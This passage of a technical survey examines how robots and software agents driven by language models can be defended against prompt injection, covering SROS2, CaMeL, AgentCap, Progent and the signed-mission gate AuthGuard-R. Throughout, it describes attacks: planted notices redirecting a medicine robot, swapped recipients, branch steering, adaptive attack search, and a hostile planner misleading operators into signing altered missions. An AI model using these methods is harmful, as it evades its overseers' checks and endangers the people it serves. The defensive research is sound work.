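A better arrangement would put a separate checking program on the robot. SROS2 would let rosbridge publish only to a "requested speed" topic and deny it access to the real wheel-speed topic, so the planner's speeds would have to go through the checker. The checker would read the requested speeds, apply the numerical limit that SROS2 lacks, and publish acceptable values to the wheel-speed topic. Navigation goals would need their own checker.

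The checker and rosbridge would have to run as separate processes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues explain that programs in the same process share one security enclave, with one identity and one set of permissions. The checker's private key also has to be out of the planner's reach. In *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) point out that DDS security assumes a secure operating system. They attacked it with a spy process on the same computer and by tampering with a configuration file.

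Researchers have found other weaknesses in SROS2 itself. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) found three design flaws that let an attacker keep access without authorisation, including one in how participants discover each other. According to the team's project page, *secure sros2*, the ROS 2 developers adopted one remedy, a way to cancel certificates, in July 2022. More recently, in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi devised attacks that gain extra privileges or leak information when several parties share a system.

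Setting the permissions correctly is also laborious. SROS2 can draft a policy by observing a running robot, but it takes a snapshot, so it easily misses brief events such as service calls and action requests. For a robot with a planner, the draft could omit the navigation action. Developers then run the robot, look for refused messages and add permissions until everything works. They may use wildcards for names that change, which makes the policy easier to maintain but can give a program more access than it needs. Some operators don't even restrict network access. The survey cites a count of more than 643 DDS services reachable from the public internet, in 34 countries.

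No ROS permissions policy could limit the hospital robot to the nurses' station. ROS defines access as the ability to act on a named object, for example by publishing to a topic. Goals for the nurses' station and the loading dock use the same navigation action and differ only in their coordinates, and the permissions file has no field for coordinates.

A developer could get around this by creating a separate action for each destination and having a trusted program translate each action into coordinates. SROS2 could then permit the action for the nurses' station and deny the others. This might be manageable for a robot with six destinations, but every new errand would require a newly signed file. As of 2022, SROS2 had no special tools for delivering such files securely, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues listed updating keys and certificates among its limitations. SROS2 is better suited to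 permissions that stay the same for months than to one that should expire when the tray arrives.

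## CaMeL and AgentCap: capabilities for software agents, applied to robots

Security researchers have already built permissions that cover one task and then expire, but they built them for software agents, in which a language model reads email, books travel or makes payments for someone. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits what untrusted data can influence. AgentCap, from November 2026, issues a short-lived signed grant for each action. Both borrow the idea of a capability, an unforgeable token of permission, from 1960s operating systems.

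### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on the design in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as emails, but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under placeholder names, and the privileged model handles only the names, so it never reads an attacker's words.

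This leaves a gap, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the plan, but can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Every step then runs in the right order, but the document goes to the attacker.

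CaMeL closes the gap by checking values as well as steps:

1. The privileged model reads the trusted request and a description of the tools, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted material, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
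4. The interpreter tags every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds of tag: one records where a value came from, and the other records who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call and its tags and then allows or refuses it. A policy might allow email only to trusted recipients and ask the user about anyone else.

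CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities." They travel with data, whereas a capability in Dennis and Van Horn's sense gives a program the right to use something.

The design protects an honest planner from hostile data but does much less against a hostile planner, because it assumes that the privileged model writes the program the user wanted. A planner with a backdoor could write a harmful program, and only the policies could block it. The planner could also weaken the policies. In the version that Nikolaou and colleagues built, a value written directly into the program counts as trusted, so a hostile planner could write in the attacker's address.

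### What CaMeL costs, and what later work changed

CaMeL's designers say that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. Later tests support the security claim but show that CaMeL fails many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL's released code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49. Its policies blocked at least 17 of the other 48, though all were harmless.

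The policies seem to account for much of CaMeL's loss in task success. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching them on halved CaMeL's success on the banking tasks. Several other studies left the policies off and so tested only the separation of steps from data.

Writing the program in advance causes some tasks to fail even without policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a benchmark about industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the program needed a step that became apparent only after it had fetched some data.

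Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the protection can fail when one CaMeL agent instructs another. In their example, a coordinating agent fetched a list of job applicants from a database and asked a second agent to send Julie a summary. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator never read that instruction, but its program pasted the summary into the second agent's instructions, which that agent treated as trusted. The second agent also emailed the list to the attacker.

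Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. Across the five models, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0% with the two channels. The same failure could occur on a robot whose planner writes instructions for a second model that moves the arm.

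Garby and colleagues identified a subtler fault in the tags. If a program changes a value only when some condition holds, an unchanged value also reveals something about the condition. CaMeL's interpreter adds the condition's tag only when the change happens, so an unchanged value can wrongly keep a clean tag. Their small programming language, LLMbda, comes with a computer-checked proof that its tags track such influences. An agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks.

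### "Take the parcel to the open desk"

Suppose an operator gives a robot this request in a lobby with three desks. A CaMeL planner would write something like the following before it received any camera image:

```
desk = look("Which desk is open?",
            choices=[DESK_1, DESK_2, DESK_3, NONE])
if desk == NONE:
    ask_operator()
else:
    parcel = find(ORDER_NUMBER, within=COLLECTION_SHELF)
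    pick_up(parcel)
    drive_to(desk)
    put_down(parcel, desk)
```

The functions "look" and "find" call a quarantined vision model. The planner needs some values from the camera, but other values should never come from the camera.

| Value | Source | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the steps | Operator's request, through the planner | The camera cannot add a step |
| Possible desks | Building map | The program lists them in advance |
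| Which desk is open | Camera | One of the listed desks, or none |
| Which parcel | Operator's order number | The barcode must match |
| Where to grip | Camera | A point on the collection shelf |
| Top speed and grip force | Controller's fixed settings | No model can change them |

A notice telling the robot to take the parcel to the loading dock would have no effect, because the loading dock is not among the choices. But if someone hung an "open" sign on desk 3, the robot would deliver the parcel there. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering, in which false data makes the program take a branch that the planner wrote for other circumstances. They used advertisements disguised as cookie notices to demonstrate it on agents that operate a computer from screenshots.

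*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that branch steering succeeded against the plain two-model design in 89.5% of test cases. The paper's own system, COBRA, stopped every attack and kept 97% of the plain design's success on ordinary tasks. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, COBRA fixes which websites, operations and values each branch of the program may use. If the request leaves out a critical value that no authorised source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it. The parcel robot could likewise ask the operator which desk to use, or accept a desk only if the staff rota also lists it as open.

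Replanning is harder to accommodate. The desk may close while the robot is on its way, the parcel may split, or a person may offer to take it. CaMeL's planner has to write a branch for each possibility without seeing any of them. Foerster and colleagues measured how much this adds when an agent works from images:

| Average per program | AgentDojo | Computer use from screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
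| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

About half the steps in each larger program were fallbacks that did not run. Even so, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen before each action.

A robot has an advantage here because its program needs no branch for a chair in the way, which the navigation software already steers around. The planner has to account in advance only for events that change what the robot should do.

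The robot could also replan during the task, provided the planner receives only answers from a fixed list. Willison's 2023 design allows this exception because an answer such as "desk 2" cannot carry an instruction. The answer can still be false, however, and an attacker who controls the scene could look for a sequence of answers that produces a bad plan. With four possible answers per look, 20 looks allow 4^20 sequences, or about a trillion. The list also needs an "other" option that brings in the operator for cases it doesn't cover, such as a split parcel.

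Peters-Gill and colleagues also noticed a problem that can occur without an attacker. An agent asked for data on one machine or period sometimes returned data for a similar one, and the program continued anyway. In the same way, a vision model might return the nearest box when the right parcel is missing, so the table requires a matching barcode.

### AgentCap's short-lived grants

AgentCap suits replanning better because its planner can read everything and choose each action as it goes. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) places ordinary code between the planner and its tools. The planner requests an action and declares a purpose. If the request passes, a policy engine issues a signed token for that action, and a separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call.

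Each token names one agent, session, action, resource and purpose, along with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

- AgentCap has not suspended the agent for earlier suspicious behaviour.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
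- Protected values, such as the recipient of a payment, have support from a trusted source.
- The policy permits the declared purpose for this action.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds tokens for any required earlier steps, such as checking the balance.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out.

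The declared purpose offers little protection against a hostile planner, which will declare whatever the policy accepts. AgentCap's check on protected values is more useful because it compares a recipient with the operator's task and other trusted records. A planner therefore can't make an address trusted just by writing it, as it could in CaMeLoT.

The trust score starts at 0.8, and each refused or anomalous call multiplies it by 0.7. After two such calls the score is 0.39 and the agent loses permission to change anything. After three it is 0.27 and AgentCap suspends the agent. This slows down a planner that probes for gaps, but an attacker could also use it to stop a robot. A sign that led the planner to request three forbidden actions would leave the robot stopped in the corridor with the parcel in its gripper.

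An agent can pass on part of its authority, for instance from a planner that manages a building to the planner of one robot. Write a for the action, r for the resource, b for the number of calls, e for the expiry time and d for how many more times the holder may pass the authority on. A child token, with primed values, must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

A building planner with permission for three deliveries to desk 2 before noon could give a robot permission for one delivery there before 11:30. The robot could not extend the deadline or switch to desk 3. Each agent signs the token it passes on, and the gateway checks the whole chain back to the policy engine. In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. However, the rule against enlarging authority applies to each robot separately, so the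 planner could give two robots three deliveries each unless the gateway also counts their deliveries against the planner's limit.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks hidden in tool results.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks succeeding: without, with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack: without, with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
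| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% |

Without an attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. CaMeL lowered it much more in the reruns above, though the models and settings differ.

The zeros for GPT-5.4 are partly due to the model. Both models had the same policies, so a fully hostile planner could do at least what the successful attacks on GPT-4o did. Some of those attacks only aimed to make the model write something, which a check on tools can't prevent. The others used a value that the policy had not marked as protected, or one that arrived through a field without a provenance label. The researchers also wrote the policies from descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, whereas a robot's owner would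 have to write them without a list of the errands in advance.

### Progent's narrowing rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem by having a language model write the rules for each task. The rules set conditions on a tool's name and the values passed to it, for example that the agent may send messages only to Alice. As the agent learns more, the model proposes new rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules permit anything that the old ones did not. If they don't, Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise they need approval, as 6% of changes did in the AgentDojo tests.

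With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when it approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's own comparison, Progent completed fewer ordinary tasks than AgentCap (68% versus 78% with GPT-4o), often because its rules permitted only the values the model had predicted.

### What a body changes

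Robot actions are hard to undo. If a policy refuses the last step of an email task, the email stays unsent. If it refuses to let a robot put down a parcel, the robot is still holding it. It therefore helps to check the whole program before the robot moves. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, does this for CaMeL with temporal logic much like RoboGuard's. A suitable rule for the parcel would be

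AG(pick_up → AF(put_down)),

where A means "on every path through the program". Whenever the robot picks something up, every continuation must include putting it down. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a computer security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot express, so this demonstrates the extra kinds of rule rather than a general rate of detection. The check also establishes only that the program contains the step. A policy could still refuse the step when the robot reaches it, so the robot also needs a safe ending that it may always carry out, such as returning the parcel to the shelf.

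Physical actions take time, so permission has to last as long as the movement. AgentCap's gateway verifies a token just before forwarding a call, and AgentCap describes no further check while the action runs. A two-minute drive that began one second before its token expired would continue for 119 seconds after expiry. AgentCap's median verification time is 80 microseconds, under 2% of a five-millisecond control cycle, so the controller could plausibly check the token throughout the drive. It would also need to know how to stop safely if a check failed. A lease bound to one motion, as on the excavator discussed later, directly addresses the problem of permission expiring mid-movement.

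Places and objects are hard to name exactly. Trusted software can check whether an email address matches the user's request, but it has to turn "desk 2" into an area on a map first, as it would under ROS 2's permissions. AgentCap's delegation rule also keeps the resource identical, so permission for the ground floor cannot be narrowed to desk 2. Progent's solver could check this kind of narrowing. If one rule allows x from 0 to 20 metres and y from 0 to 10, the solver can confirm that a two-metre square around the desk lies within those limits.

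Actions can be as ambiguous as places. Zingrillo and colleagues point out that the same mouse click may open a harmless tab or confirm a bank transfer. COBRA therefore checks the network request the click sends, which specifies the operation. Opening a gripper is harmless above a desk and dangerous above a stairwell, but a robot sends no equivalent message that specifies the consequence, so the gate has to infer it from the surroundings.

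The gate depends on sensors for this, and a provenance label does not show whether a reading is true. A policy also cannot refuse every value from the camera, because the robot needs them for every grasp. LLMbda has a command, endorse, for upgrading an untrusted value, so an auditor can find each place where a program uses it. A robot might endorse the camera's position for desk 2 only if that position is within half a metre of the one on the building map. The attacker could then move the delivery point by at most half a metre, provided the map and the robot's estimate of its own position are correct.

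The tests of CaMeL, AgentCap and Progent described above used only software tasks, not robots. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not yet handle images. The percentages therefore give little indication of how often these designs would block a legitimate delivery, or leave one half finished.

*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) packages a robot's skills into modules that an owner can install, activate and remove. In this paper, "capability" means an ability, such as grasping, not a security token. Each module declares the permissions it needs, and a separate policy layer decides what the robot may do, so the same module can run under strict rules in one building and looser ones in another.

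In simulated trials with a Franka Panda arm, the policy layer blocked every invalid action, a result the researchers say follows deterministically from its design. None of their eight experiments tested prompt injection. Permissions are also declared for each module, not for each task. A grasping module with access to the whole shelf would keep that access for every parcel, so a hostile planner could use it to take the wrong one. Preventing that would require a limit tied to the operator's order, such as an AgentCap token for a single parcel.

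## AuthGuard-R: a signed mission the planner cannot change

AuthGuard-R ties a robot's permissions to one order that its operator has signed. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital delivery robot. An operator authorises the robot to carry medicine package P1 from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera captures a printed notice saying that Station 101 has closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The planner treats the notice as a change of orders and plans a route to Station 103. The robot would deliver the medicine to the wrong station, even though it would not hit anyone or break a speed limit on the way.

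AuthGuard-R's gate compares the new destination with the signed one and blocks the change, without checking whether the notice is malicious, out of date or true. The robot can then stop and ask the operator, who can sign a new mission for Station 103 if Station 101 really has closed.

### Plans that are safe but unauthorised

Chepuri and Srivastava call this attack safety-compliant mission hijacking. It succeeds when the robot can carry out the plan, every step passes the safety check, and at least one step falls outside the mission. They write this as

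SCMH = X × SA × (1 − AA),

where X is 1 if the robot can execute the plan, SA is 1 if every step is safe, and AA is 1 if every step is authorised. Each is otherwise 0. For the detour to Station 103, the result is 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

A safety check passes this plan because it has no information about the order. It would pass a gentle trip to the loading dock for the same reason. Stricter safety rules would not help, because a rule that kept the robot away from Station 103 would also block genuine deliveries there.

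The same attack can make a robot arm pick up the wrong container, or send a robot through a private office on its way to the right place. It can also switch on a camera that the errand doesn't need, or make a robot move faster than the mission allows but still below the general safety limit.

Software agents have the same weakness, as the swapped email address in the CaMeL example showed. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that keep the intended action but change one of its values, such as the account that receives a payment. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded in 93% of 144 cases with Qwen3.6-27B and in 58% with GPT-4o.

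### From a request to a signed mission

The operator makes a request in ordinary language, and a program called the mission compiler turns it into a structured record. The compiler may use a language model to propose the entries, but ordinary code checks their format and the operator has to confirm them. A request to "bring the package to the office" goes no further until the operator has identified one package and one office. For the medicine delivery, the record might include:

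| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Robot | Delivery robot 7 |
| Actions | Drive, pick up, carry, put down |
| Object | Package P1 |
| Places | Pharmacy Desk A, public corridor, Nurse Station 101 |
| Numerical limits | At most 1 metre per second |
| Conditions on the robot's state | Put P1 down only at Station 101 |
| Expiry | 14:30 today |
| Approval rule | A supervisor must also approve entry to a restricted area |

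The record also contains a mission number, the issuer's identity, the original request, a version number and a nonce, which is a number used only once. The planner may do only what the record lists. It can't shoot video on this errand, for instance, even if nobody thought to prohibit it.

The operator then signs the record with a private key. The prototype uses Ed25519, a standard signature scheme in which only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature covers a hash of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if any entry changes, so if someone edits 101 to 103, the signature no longer matches. The original sentence stays in the record for people to read, but the gate uses only the structured entries.

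Whereas AgentCap issues a token for each action, AuthGuard-R has the operator sign the mission once, before the planner starts. The planner can then replan any number of times within that mission.

### Checking each action

A planner may produce tool calls, Python code or free text. Trusted software called the normaliser converts each step into a fixed form that lists the action type, object, starting place, destination, tool, and numbers such as speed. It must reject a step with an unknown object instead of substituting the nearest match.

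The authorization gate then decides whether the mission permits the step. Chepuri and Srivastava write Π_M(s, t) for the set of actions that mission M permits in state s at time t. This is the earlier set of permitted commands, A(m, s), with time added. An action a is authorised exactly when it belongs to that set, which requires every individual check to pass:

Auth(M, a, s, t) = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₘ.

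The symbol ∧ means "and". The checks cover the robot's identity, the expiry time, the action and tool, the object, the places, the numerical limits, any conditions on the robot's state, and the source of each protected value.

That last check uses provenance labels. AuthGuard-R labels each value separately because a single prompt may mix the operator's order, text from a sign, and the planner's explanation.

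| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Operator | Create or change ordinary mission entries |
| Supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted sensors | Update the robot's state, such as its position |
| Camera text, speech, retrieved documents | Supply observations |
| Planner | Propose actions |

In the case of the notice, the gate can refuse the plan just by comparing 103 with 101. The label matters more when the mission leaves a choice open. Suppose an operator signs a mission that permits either station but lets only a supervisor choose. Station 103 is then an acceptable value, but the gate should still refuse it if it came from a notice instead of the supervisor.

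The gate also keeps a register of missions. After a delivery, it marks the mission as completed, so an attacker who replays the same signed record cannot make the robot fetch the medicine again. This protection fails if, after a crash, the gate restores an older copy of the register in which the mission is still active. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore call for stable storage, a counter that can't go backwards, or a trusted remote record.

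Each mission names one robot, and the gate compares that name with an identity stored securely on the robot. A small trolley and an industrial arm may both accept a command to move an object, so permission for the trolley should not work on the arm.

Riskier actions need more signatures. Each action gets a score based on what it is, where it happens, the force involved and its effect on privacy, and the score determines whether one person, two people or a larger fixed number must approve it. The planner cannot lower the score by describing an action more mildly, because the score uses the action's normalised form. Each approval applies to one version of the mission and a limited set of actions, so permission to enter one restricted room does not cover the others.

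A separate safety gate also checks every action, and the controller receives only actions that both gates accept. If the authorization gate crashes, ordinary movement stops, but a small emergency policy, authorized in advance, can still let the robot halt, release a dangerous grip, return to a marked safe position or call for help.

### One wrong field out of six

Chepuri and Srivastava also define a score for how far an action departs from its mission. Each protected field j has a weight wⱼ, and dⱼ is 1 if the field breaks the mission and 0 if it does not:

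D = Σ wⱼdⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Take six fields of equal weight: action, object, starting place, destination, numerical values and provenance. If only the destination is wrong,

D = (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 1/6, or about 0.17.

If the gate also counted the camera as a forbidden source for the destination, the score would be 2/6.

By this measure, the trip to Station 103 is five-sixths correct, but the patient at Station 101 gets no medicine. The gate therefore rejects any action with a score above zero. If it allowed scores up to 0.2, an attacker could change one field of every action, and would choose the most useful field.

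A plan's score is the score of its worst action, because averaging would let an attacker hide a bad step among good ones. In a ten-step plan with one wrong destination, the average would be only 1/60.

The size of the score is still useful for finding attacks. MissionPAIR, the attack program in the same paper, gives the planner misleading material, then checks whether the resulting plan is executable, passes the safety gate and has a score above zero. If any check fails, it revises the material and tries again. RoboPAIR searches for harmful plans, while MissionPAIR is designed to avoid obviously harmful ones because a safety gate might catch them.

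### What the proofs establish

The soundness proof assumes, for contradiction, that the gate has accepted an action it should have refused, and has two cases. In the first, the operator never signed the mission, so the attacker must have forged a signature or found two missions with the same hash. Both are practically impossible if the cryptography is sound. In the second, the operator signed the mission, but the action lies outside it. The cryptography protects only the signed record, so the proof rules out this case by assuming that the policy-checking code is correct.

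The non-escalation proof is shorter. The permitted set depends only on the signed mission, the state and the time. Nothing the planner writes is used to compute this set, and the planner cannot sign a new mission. Every action the gate accepts was therefore already within the operator's grant. The same holds for a whole plan if the gate checks each step.

Neither proof guarantees that the medicine arrives, because a hostile planner could wait in the corridor until the mission expires at 14:30. The proofs also do not cover a mission that expires while the robot is driving, a case that the excavator design in the next section addresses.

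### Tests with hand-built attacks and two planners

In their first experiment, Chepuri and Srivastava wrote eleven unauthorised actions and seven harmless ones by hand. The unauthorised actions included a wrong destination, a wrong object, excessive values, a replayed mission and a mission meant for another robot. All eleven attacks succeeded with no defence. They also succeeded with only the safety gate, because the researchers had designed them to obey its rules. With both gates, no attack succeeded and all seven harmless actions went through.

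The eleven attacks show that the code implements its checks. The seven harmless actions provide very little evidence about false alarms. Even if they were a random sample of ordinary work, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35%, at 95% confidence.

The second experiment used two real language models as planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much more compliant Qwen2.5 7B. Each received an authorised mission and text that claimed to change it, presented as camera text, a speech transcript or a printed note. Some attacks used fixed templates that grew more forceful over up to three rounds. In the others, MissionPAIR used a second copy of the same model to revise the text after each response. The table shows in how many of ten trials the planner proposed an unauthorised action.

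| Attempted change | Claude, fixed | Claude, adaptive | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different goal | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Different object | 10 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Wider area | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Higher numerical values | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Extra tool or sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Observation treated as an order | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Total out of 60 | 11 (18%) | 12 (20%) | 50 (83%) | 36 (60%) |

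Claude rejected most of the attempted changes but swapped the object in every fixed-template trial. The adaptive attack succeeded against Claude in two categories where the templates had failed, but against Qwen it did worse than the templates overall. An operator would have trouble predicting either pattern.

AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 unauthorised actions, as its design almost guarantees. Once the normaliser has recorded "Station 103" as the destination, a comparison with "Station 101" will always fail, whichever model proposed that destination and however persuasive the notice was. The trials add some evidence that the normaliser represented these outputs correctly, but the outputs covered only five kinds of change, and repeated trials of the same attack probably produced many similar actions.

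The prototype, about 1,800 lines of Python, checked symbolic descriptions of actions. The tests used no robot or simulator, so they did not cover what a robot does when the gate blocks a step partway through an errand. Chepuri and Srivastava leave a ROS 2 version, and tests alongside a realistic safety gate such as RoboGuard, for later work.

### The missing battery condition

An early run with Claude exposed a failure that no signature could have prevented. The robot was supposed to return to base only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the mission policy permitted the return without that condition. The gate therefore accepted the planner's proposal to return without a low-battery report.

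The gate had worked as the proofs require, because the policy as written allowed the action. When the researchers added the missing condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. The perfect score in the main trials can't include the gate's original decision to allow the action.

The researchers could recognise the mistake because they had designed the scenario and knew what the policy was meant to require. In a working hospital, the log would contain a valid mission and an authorised action, and the only sign of trouble might be a nurse asking where the medicine was. Making the policy stricter is also an awkward fix, because a robot that can never return without a fresh signature could run out of battery and block a doorway.

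### Who writes the policy

Language models often leave out conditions of this kind. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the requirements from three written descriptions of robot tasks. The model missed 28 of the 71 requirements that the researchers had identified by hand. In a scenario where a person guides a transport robot, it missed the constraints on battery charge and human fatigue, although it captured such constraints in the other two. It also added plausible requirements that the descriptions did not contain.

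Checking that a policy is well formed does not reveal the gap. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had Claude translate access rules for ordinary computer systems into code. With a single prompt, Claude left out the required condition in four of nine rules that depended on an item's status, such as "pending", and in three of five that depended on who owned a record. All of this code compiled, but each omission made the rule broader than intended, as with the return to base.

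They fixed this by breaking each rule into parts and then using ordinary code to check for particular omissions. If the original sentence contains "their own records" but the generated rule has no ownership condition, the code sends the rule back for correction. This eliminated both kinds of omission in the test set. A mission compiler could use the same method for phrases such as "if the battery is low".

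It would not help if the operator never mentioned the battery. To catch that omission, the compiler needs rules about the robot itself, such as a rule that any mission permitting a return to base must state a battery threshold. An engineer still has to think of that rule, but only once for each type of robot instead of once per mission.

People can also make mistakes when they write the policies, and *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that even simple handwritten policies are hard to check for unintended permissions. In its example of a model's mistake, a rule meant to cover "project-data/*" covers "project-*" instead, which matches many more files. A similar mistake in a robot policy, such as naming a whole corridor instead of one doorway, would be just as easy to overlook.

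*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that incomplete specifications limit end-to-end guarantees more than weak checking algorithms do. Nobody has yet found a way to prove that a translation from ordinary language into a formal policy is correct. AuthGuard-R's security therefore depends on the operator's confirmation, which the live trials did not test.

### What the operator confirms

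It is hard to notice a missing condition by reading a list of permitted actions. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes an alternative for farm robots. One language model writes the mission, and another independently writes a formal specification of what the mission should do. Software then generates example runs that satisfy the specification, and a person or a third model decides whether they match the request. The farm experiments used a language model rather than a person for this last step. In a hospital, an example in which the robot returned to base with its battery at 90% would make the missing condition obvious, but the operator would have to see that example, and a handful of samples may not include it.

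Operators may also avoid deciding in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three kinds of permission system in a study of 113 people supervising a simulated software agent. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action individually. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the standing rules, participants had personally approved 133.

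A hostile planner cannot change Station 101 to Station 103 in a signed mission, but it can report to the operator that Station 101 has closed and request a signature for a new mission. A busy operator who has already signed six genuine updates that morning may well sign this one too.

A better approval screen can reduce such mistakes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four screens with 80 people who reviewed requests from a software agent. They approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, and 24.2% with a screen that quoted the user's original restriction, gave the exact action and explained its consequence in light of earlier steps. Most of the gain came from the added information, since a plain log with the same facts had a rate of 32.5%, and the difference between it and the best screen could be due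 to chance. The best screen also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds.

The screen must also show what the operator is signing. If the planner writes the description, it can display Station 101 while submitting a mission for Station 103, and the signature will still be valid. *Approval Laundering* (2026) lists this among the ways an approved action can differ from the executed one in coding agents. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares the problem with European payment rules, which require the payer to see the amount and the payee, and tie the authentication code to both so that changing either invalidates the code.

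Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that generates the approval card directly from the action awaiting a signature and puts any explanation from the agent in a box marked as untrusted. In one test, an agent added a hidden recipient to an email. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the email when shown the agent's description but refused it when shown the gateway's card. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how often people would notice the added recipient. Flooding a simulated person with approval requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

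AuthGuard-R needs a display of this kind. Chepuri and Srivastava list the mission compiler and the key store in their trusted computing base but do not mention the screen. If the planner's software drove the screen, a hostile planner could get its own mission signed without breaking any cryptography.

### What the gate must know about the action and the robot

Even a correct, properly confirmed mission protects the robot only if the gate receives an accurate description of each action. A fault in the normaliser could turn two different commands into the same entry. If it recorded both "put down" and "drop" as "put down", the gate would approve dropping an object from shoulder height, even with a valid signature and a correct policy check. None of the attack categories in the tests targeted the normaliser, although a hostile planner would benefit from finding commands that it records incorrectly.

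Provenance labels need the same care. In the live trials, the test software could assign them reliably because the researchers had inserted the misleading text themselves. On a working robot, the planner may combine the operator's order, a sign and an earlier conversation into one destination. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, measured how much accurate labels matter in software agents. Their monitor lets a web page supply the body of an email but not the recipient. With correct labels, it blocked every attack and allowed every harmless action in 17 scenarios. When software had to infer where values came from, it was right only 77.4% of the time on 20 real tools.

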